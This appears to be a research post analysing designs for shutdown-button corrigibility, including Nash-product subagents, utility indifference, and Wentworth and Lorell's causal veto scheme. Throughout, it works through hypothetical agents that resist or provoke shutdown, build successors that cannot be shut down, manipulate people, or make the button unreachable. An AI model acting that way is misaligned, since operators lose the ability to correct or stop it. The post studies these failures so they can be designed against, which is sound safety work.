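All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected value of the product $T \times S$, multiplying the utilities before averaging. A utility of 0 therefore serves as the disagreement point for each member.

Suppose the task member gets 0.8 if the system keeps running and 0.2 if it shuts down, and $c_H$ is 1. After a press, shutting down scores 0.2 and carrying on scores $0.8\,c_L$, so the agent disobeys if $c_L$ is above 0.25. If the designer sets $c_L$ to 0, carrying on scores 0 and the agent shuts down.

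This fails if shutting down gives the task member exactly 0, because obeying and disobeying then both score zero. The designer can fix this by adding a constant to the task member's utility. Any positive constant will do here, because disobedience still scores exactly zero, whereas in the translation example the constant had to be large enough to outweigh B's preference for resisting.

The zero has less effect if the agent isn't sure that anyone pressed the button. Suppose $c_M$ is 0.25 and, after an unclear signal, the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a press. Carrying on scores $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.14$, because the case with a press contributes nothing. Shutting down scores $0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.095$, so the agent carries on. It shuts down only if it thinks the chance of a press is above about 43 percent.

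### Why the agent still cares about the button

The agent must obey the shutdown button, but it also mustn't prevent or cause the press. A.H. shows that the product gives it a reason to do one or the other. The agent scores 0.2 if it shuts down after a press and $0.8\,c_M$ if it carries on without one. It therefore prefers no press if $c_M$ is 0.5 (0.4 against 0.2) and prefers a press if $c_M$ is 0.1 (0.08 against 0.2). It is indifferent only if $c_M$ is exactly 0.25.

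The agent will give up some task performance to get the result it prefers. Suppose the chance of a press is one half, and the agent can lower it to a tenth or raise it to nine tenths. Either change reduces the task member's utility by 10 percent, whether or not the press occurs.

| $c_M$ | Leave the button alone | Hinder a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.342 | 0.198 |
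| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.083 | 0.169 |

Even a designer who found the right value of $c_M$ couldn't rely on it for long. If better equipment raised the task member's utility from running to 0.9, the balance point would fall to 0.22, and an agent with $c_M$ at 0.25 would start to prefer no press. Unequal weights only move the balance point. If the task member had nine times the shutdown member's weight, it would be about 0.000004.

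A.H. suspects that the trouble arises because the composite behaves as if it had a single utility function, an otherwise attractive feature of the model. Thornley gives a general argument for this suspicion. Suppose an agent that makes money for its owners prefers a long run in which it makes 2 dollars to one in which it makes 1 dollar. If it is indifferent between an early shutdown and the 1-dollar run, it must prefer the 2-dollar run to the shutdown. If it is indifferent between the shutdown and the 2-dollar run, it must prefer the shutdown to the 1-dollar run. So it can be indifferent between the shutdown and at most one of the long runs, and any other long run gives it a possible reason to interfere.

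This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so that even a slight improvement to one of two equally good options settles the choice. Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such agents would have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, even if one of them became slightly better. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or tamper with its rewards.

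If exact indifference can't be achieved, a designer might prefer an agent that leans towards shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building systems whose goal is shutdown. Such a system would press its off-button if it could reach it, and if it learned to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming people. Soares and colleagues pointed out that a system that can't reach the button might do something harmful to make people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers this danger less serious than it sounds. A low $c_M$ would give A.H.'s agent the same incentive, and the table shows that the agent would neglect its work to act on it.

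### Compensating the agent for a press

Another approach is to adjust the agent's utility automatically so that the two cases always have equal utility. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed this for an AI system that its operators could destroy with explosives. Normally the system would try to seize the detonator before defying them. If it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to seize the detonator, and the operators could still stop it.

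Let $u$ be the system's original utility and $U$ its expected utility in each case. If the detonation happens, Armstrong replaces $u$ with

$$u - U(\text{detonation}) + U(\text{no detonation})$$

The second term subtracts the utility the system expected from the detonation, and the third adds the utility it would otherwise have expected. The operators can make this change without understanding the system's goals.

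Soares and colleagues apply a version of this to the shutdown button. In their earlier example, ordinary work was worth 10, or 9 if the agent interfered with the button, and the reward for shutting down was 2. Now, after a press, the agent gets an extra 8 if it left the button alone and an extra 7 if it interfered. It therefore expects 10 from leaving the button alone and 9 from either kind of interference. It still shuts down after a press, because nothing it does then changes the extra reward.

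But the agent then has no reason to prepare for shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, another post by A.H., explains why with a casino game. A player divides 100 dollars between a red box and a blue box, then receives the contents of one box, chosen by a coin toss. Before the toss, an attendant tops up the blue box to match the red one. The player should therefore put everything in the red box, as if the coin were certain to select it.

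An agent with compensation likewise optimizes only for the case in which the button isn't pressed. Suppose it coordinates delivery drones and could give them a routine for landing safely after a press. If the routine makes deliveries even slightly slower, the agent leaves it out, because the compensation offsets any crashes. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would accept any harm to a later shutdown in exchange for even the smallest gain in its ordinary work. It would also build successors that can't be shut down, as long as they worked slightly better.

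A.H.'s product does better here, because a successor that ignores the button scores zero after a press. If $c_M$ is 0.25 and the chance of a press is 50 percent, an unstoppable successor that raises the task member's utility to 1 scores 0.125, compared with 0.2 for an obedient one. But if the chance of a press is only 10 percent, the unstoppable successor scores 0.225 and the agent would build it.

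Compensation can also make an agent press its own button after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an expected utility of 5. It can build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10, and the top-up would raise the agent's utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after tails made tails less likely.

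Arbital's *Utility indifference* finds the same fault in an agent that gives a button press a fixed weight of 25 percent, however likely the press really is. If an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit Earth, this agent will commit to pressing the button only if the asteroid hits, then act as if the chance of a collision were 25 percent.

Compensation also doesn't cancel reasons to interfere with the shutdown button that come from the task itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tests a related correction in a simulated car factory. If pressing or disabling the button led to more cars, the agent would have a reason to do it despite the correction. The paper recommends building the button so that tampering uses up resources the agent could have used to make cars.

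Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from managing the news. They considered its neglect of shutdown harder to fix, because the neglect follows directly from the compensation.

### Members that take the button for granted

John Wentworth and David Lorell's proposal, which prompted A.H.'s post, tries to solve both problems. It is the design mentioned earlier in which two members can each veto an action in favour of a default. One member wants the work done and the other wants a good shutdown. The task member plans as if nobody will press the button, and the shutdown member plans as if someone will:

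$$\text{task member: } \mathbb{E}[T \mid do(\text{no press})] \qquad \text{shutdown member: } \mathbb{E}[S \mid do(\text{press})]$$

The symbol $do$ comes from the study of causation. It means that we set the button's state ourselves and ignore whatever would normally have caused it. If we learn that the arm in the coin example hasn't pressed the button, we can infer that the coin landed heads, but if we set the button to "no press", the coin is still equally likely to have landed either way. A task member that reasons like this expects 5 with or without the arm, so it has no reason to build one.

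Wentworth and Lorell expect the members to start by betting all their influence on whether the button will be pressed. The task member plans as if it won't be, so it expects to lose nothing by promising to hand over control after a press. The shutdown member plans as if the button will be pressed, so it promises to hand over control if there is no press. Once the button's state is known, the member that planned for it takes over, so the agent shuts down after a press and otherwise keeps working.

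Until then, the vetoes protect the ability to shut down. The table gives made-up utilities for the drones. The default is to send them no further instructions, in which case they make few deliveries and some crash when their batteries run out.

| First action | Task member, planning for no press | Shutdown member, planning for a press |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fly with the landing routine | 0.8 | 0.9 |
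| Fly without the landing routine | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fly with the routine and jam the button | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The shutdown member vetoes flying without the landing routine. Jamming the button uses some of the task member's resources and benefits neither member, since both treat the button's state as settled. So the drones fly with the routine, and the agent leaves the button alone. An agent with compensation would compare only the figures for when the button is not pressed, 0.9 and 0.8, and leave the routine out.

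Wentworth and Lorell don't say exactly how the members should bargain, though they would give the task member most of the power. A.H. used the Nash product for this but left out the $do$ operators, which Wentworth replied were the main missing piece. If we add them to A.H.'s model, the task member expects a utility of 0.8 and the shutdown member expects 1, so leaving the button alone gives a Nash product of 0.8. Hindering or provoking a press lowers the product to 0.72, because either one reduces the task member's expected utility by 10 percent without raising the shutdown member's. The problematic number $c_M$ no longer matters, because the shutdown member never plans for a case in which the button isn't pressed.

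The bet also addresses a worry about groups whose members can veto each other's choices. Such a group has gaps in its preferences, as John and David do when choosing a pizza, and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains that we want such a gap between the button being pressed and not being pressed. But *Why Not Subagents?* argues that members tend to make deals that close the gaps, after which the group might prefer one state of the button. Wentworth and Lorell's members also make deals, but they make the bet first because each thinks it loses nothing by betting, and the bet leaves the agent obedient.

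Setting the button by fiat predates this proposal. Arbital credits Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor with a single-agent version, which adds the agent's expected work utility with no press to its expected shutdown utility with a press. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this approach causal indifference and compare it with compensation. They find that causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building successors that can't be shut down. Wentworth and Lorell's vetoes add a safeguard, because in a sum a large enough gain in work utility can outweigh a disastrous shutdown.

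### The default action

Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default the most important new problem their design creates. A member that wants shutdown may be quite content if the default is for the system to do nothing, which is the obvious choice because it seems safe for people. Suppose the drones start on the ground, so that doing nothing is worth 0.95 to the shutdown member instead of 0.5. Flying with the landing routine is worth only 0.9 to it, so it vetoes the flight and everything else the task member proposes.

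The system then stays idle although nobody has asked it to shut down. The shutdown member's veto has the same effect as a press of the button, so it doesn't need to influence the button. Because shutdown is the fallback when members disagree, one member can stop the system by disagreeing. A designer who wanted competent work as well as obedience wouldn't accept this design.

The opposite default also fails. If the drones kept flying without a landing routine whenever the members disagreed, the task member would get 0.9 and would veto the routine. Both members must gain from agreeing, so in this example the default must be worth less than 0.8 to the task member and less than 0.9 to the shutdown member. The original default meets these conditions only because it lets some drones crash, which the operators would also want to avoid.

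One reader of the proposal suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding an option in which the system does nothing and the shutdown member gets a bonus. The two members could then trade. If flying gave the shutdown member exactly what the default did, the members could draw lots between flying and the bonus option, and both would expect to gain. But under the Nash solution, the system would be idle half the time with equal weights, and a tenth of the time with nine tenths of the weight on the task member, even if nobody had requested a shutdown. Another reader thought that finding a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original shutdown problem.

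### Acting on false beliefs

Both members plan as if the button's state were independent of the operator's decision, so an outsider could exploit them. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator will decide to press the button, and the button always works. An outsider offers to pay the system 2 dollars if the button's final state doesn't match the operator's decision, in return for 1 dollar if it does. The task member is sure that the button will stay unpressed and thinks the operator is equally likely to decide either way, so it sees an even chance of a mismatch. The shutdown member also sees an even chance, so both accept the bet, and the system loses 1 dollar every time.

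Wentworth and Lorell's defenders can reply that a system that reliably shuts down may be worth some inefficiency. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax", and argues that we should find out how much systems would otherwise resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept it. Wentworth suggests adding a third member that uses the real probabilities and cares only about winning bets inside the system. This would correct the system's odds, but Wentworth doesn't know whether it would also bring back a reason to influence the button.

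*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a more dangerous consequence in the single-agent version. An agent that plans for the button not being pressed must also consider cases in which people push it and nothing happens. They would then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent these attempts, perhaps by manipulating people, even though it never touches the button.

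Wentworth and Lorell's task member would have the same reason. The shutdown member could veto such a plan, but it has no obvious motive to, because it plans for a world in which the button press has already worked and people don't need bombs. It would object only if the plan made the shutdown itself worse than the default. The designer could include people's safety and freedom in the shutdown member's goal, but that goal would be much harder to specify correctly.

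### Investment and threats

The design above gives people only one chance to press the button. To cover later chances, Wentworth and Lorell would add a member for each time the first press might come, plus one that plans for no press. Each would have a veto. A critic objects that some of them would block any long-term investment. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and returns 10 in every later period, while the default returns nothing. A member that plans for a press before the first return counts only the cost, so it vetoes the investment.

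Wentworth replies that the members have different utility functions, and that a shutdown member needn't count the task's costs and returns. This works if the investment is money in a bank account, but less well if it makes shutdown harder. Soares and colleagues ask what a system should do if a shutdown request arrives after it has started constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building might require parts of the system to run for days. A member that cares about a clean shutdown would have good reason to veto the project, even if the operators wanted the building.

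Giving many members a veto also brings back the problem of large groups, in which some member is likely to object to almost anything. One reply is that members who plan for a button press at nearly the same time want nearly the same things, so a thousand of them may raise only a few more objections than ten would.

Members might also use their vetoes to demand more than their share. A shutdown member with only a tenth of the bargaining weight could threaten to veto every flight unless the drones spent half their time practising landings. Carrying out the threat would reduce the shutdown member's own utility from 0.9 to the default's 0.5, so the task member should give in only if the shutdown member can commit to carrying it out. A designer could avoid this problem by calculating the weighted Nash solution directly, with the default as a fixed disagreement point, instead of letting the members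 negotiate. But if the members are capable planners, each might still try to disable the other to remove its veto. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the problems they haven't solved.

### Keeping the button within reach

Because the members are indifferent to what causes a press, they also don't care whether people can reach the button. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their system has no reason to keep the button working or protect its operators. If a plan killed the operators as a side effect, neither member would object for that reason.

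The members do care about reading the button correctly. Each has bet all its influence on the result and expects to win, so a faulty sensor could only harm it. Wentworth argues that the system would therefore tamper with the signal only to make it more accurate, and that any copies it made of itself would respect the signal too. But a critic points out that the most accurate arrangement might be a button in a sealed vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people who could block the view or cut the wires, which would also leave nobody able to press the button.

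People who can reach the button still need to know when to press it. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that maximises the time a user spends talking to it. The user can ask it to stop, but may not realise that the conversations are harming them. A chatbot that is indifferent to the request has no reason to hide the harm or to mention it. Carey and Everitt's proof that causal indifference keeps the user in control has to assume that the user will ask for shutdown whenever it is needed.

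They propose requiring this instead of hoping for it. The system would pursue its task only in ways that guarantee that the user asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, that the system obeys, and that shutdown would not leave the user worse off than a neutral baseline. However, checking the first and third conditions directly requires the user's true utility function, and a system that had this function could maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.
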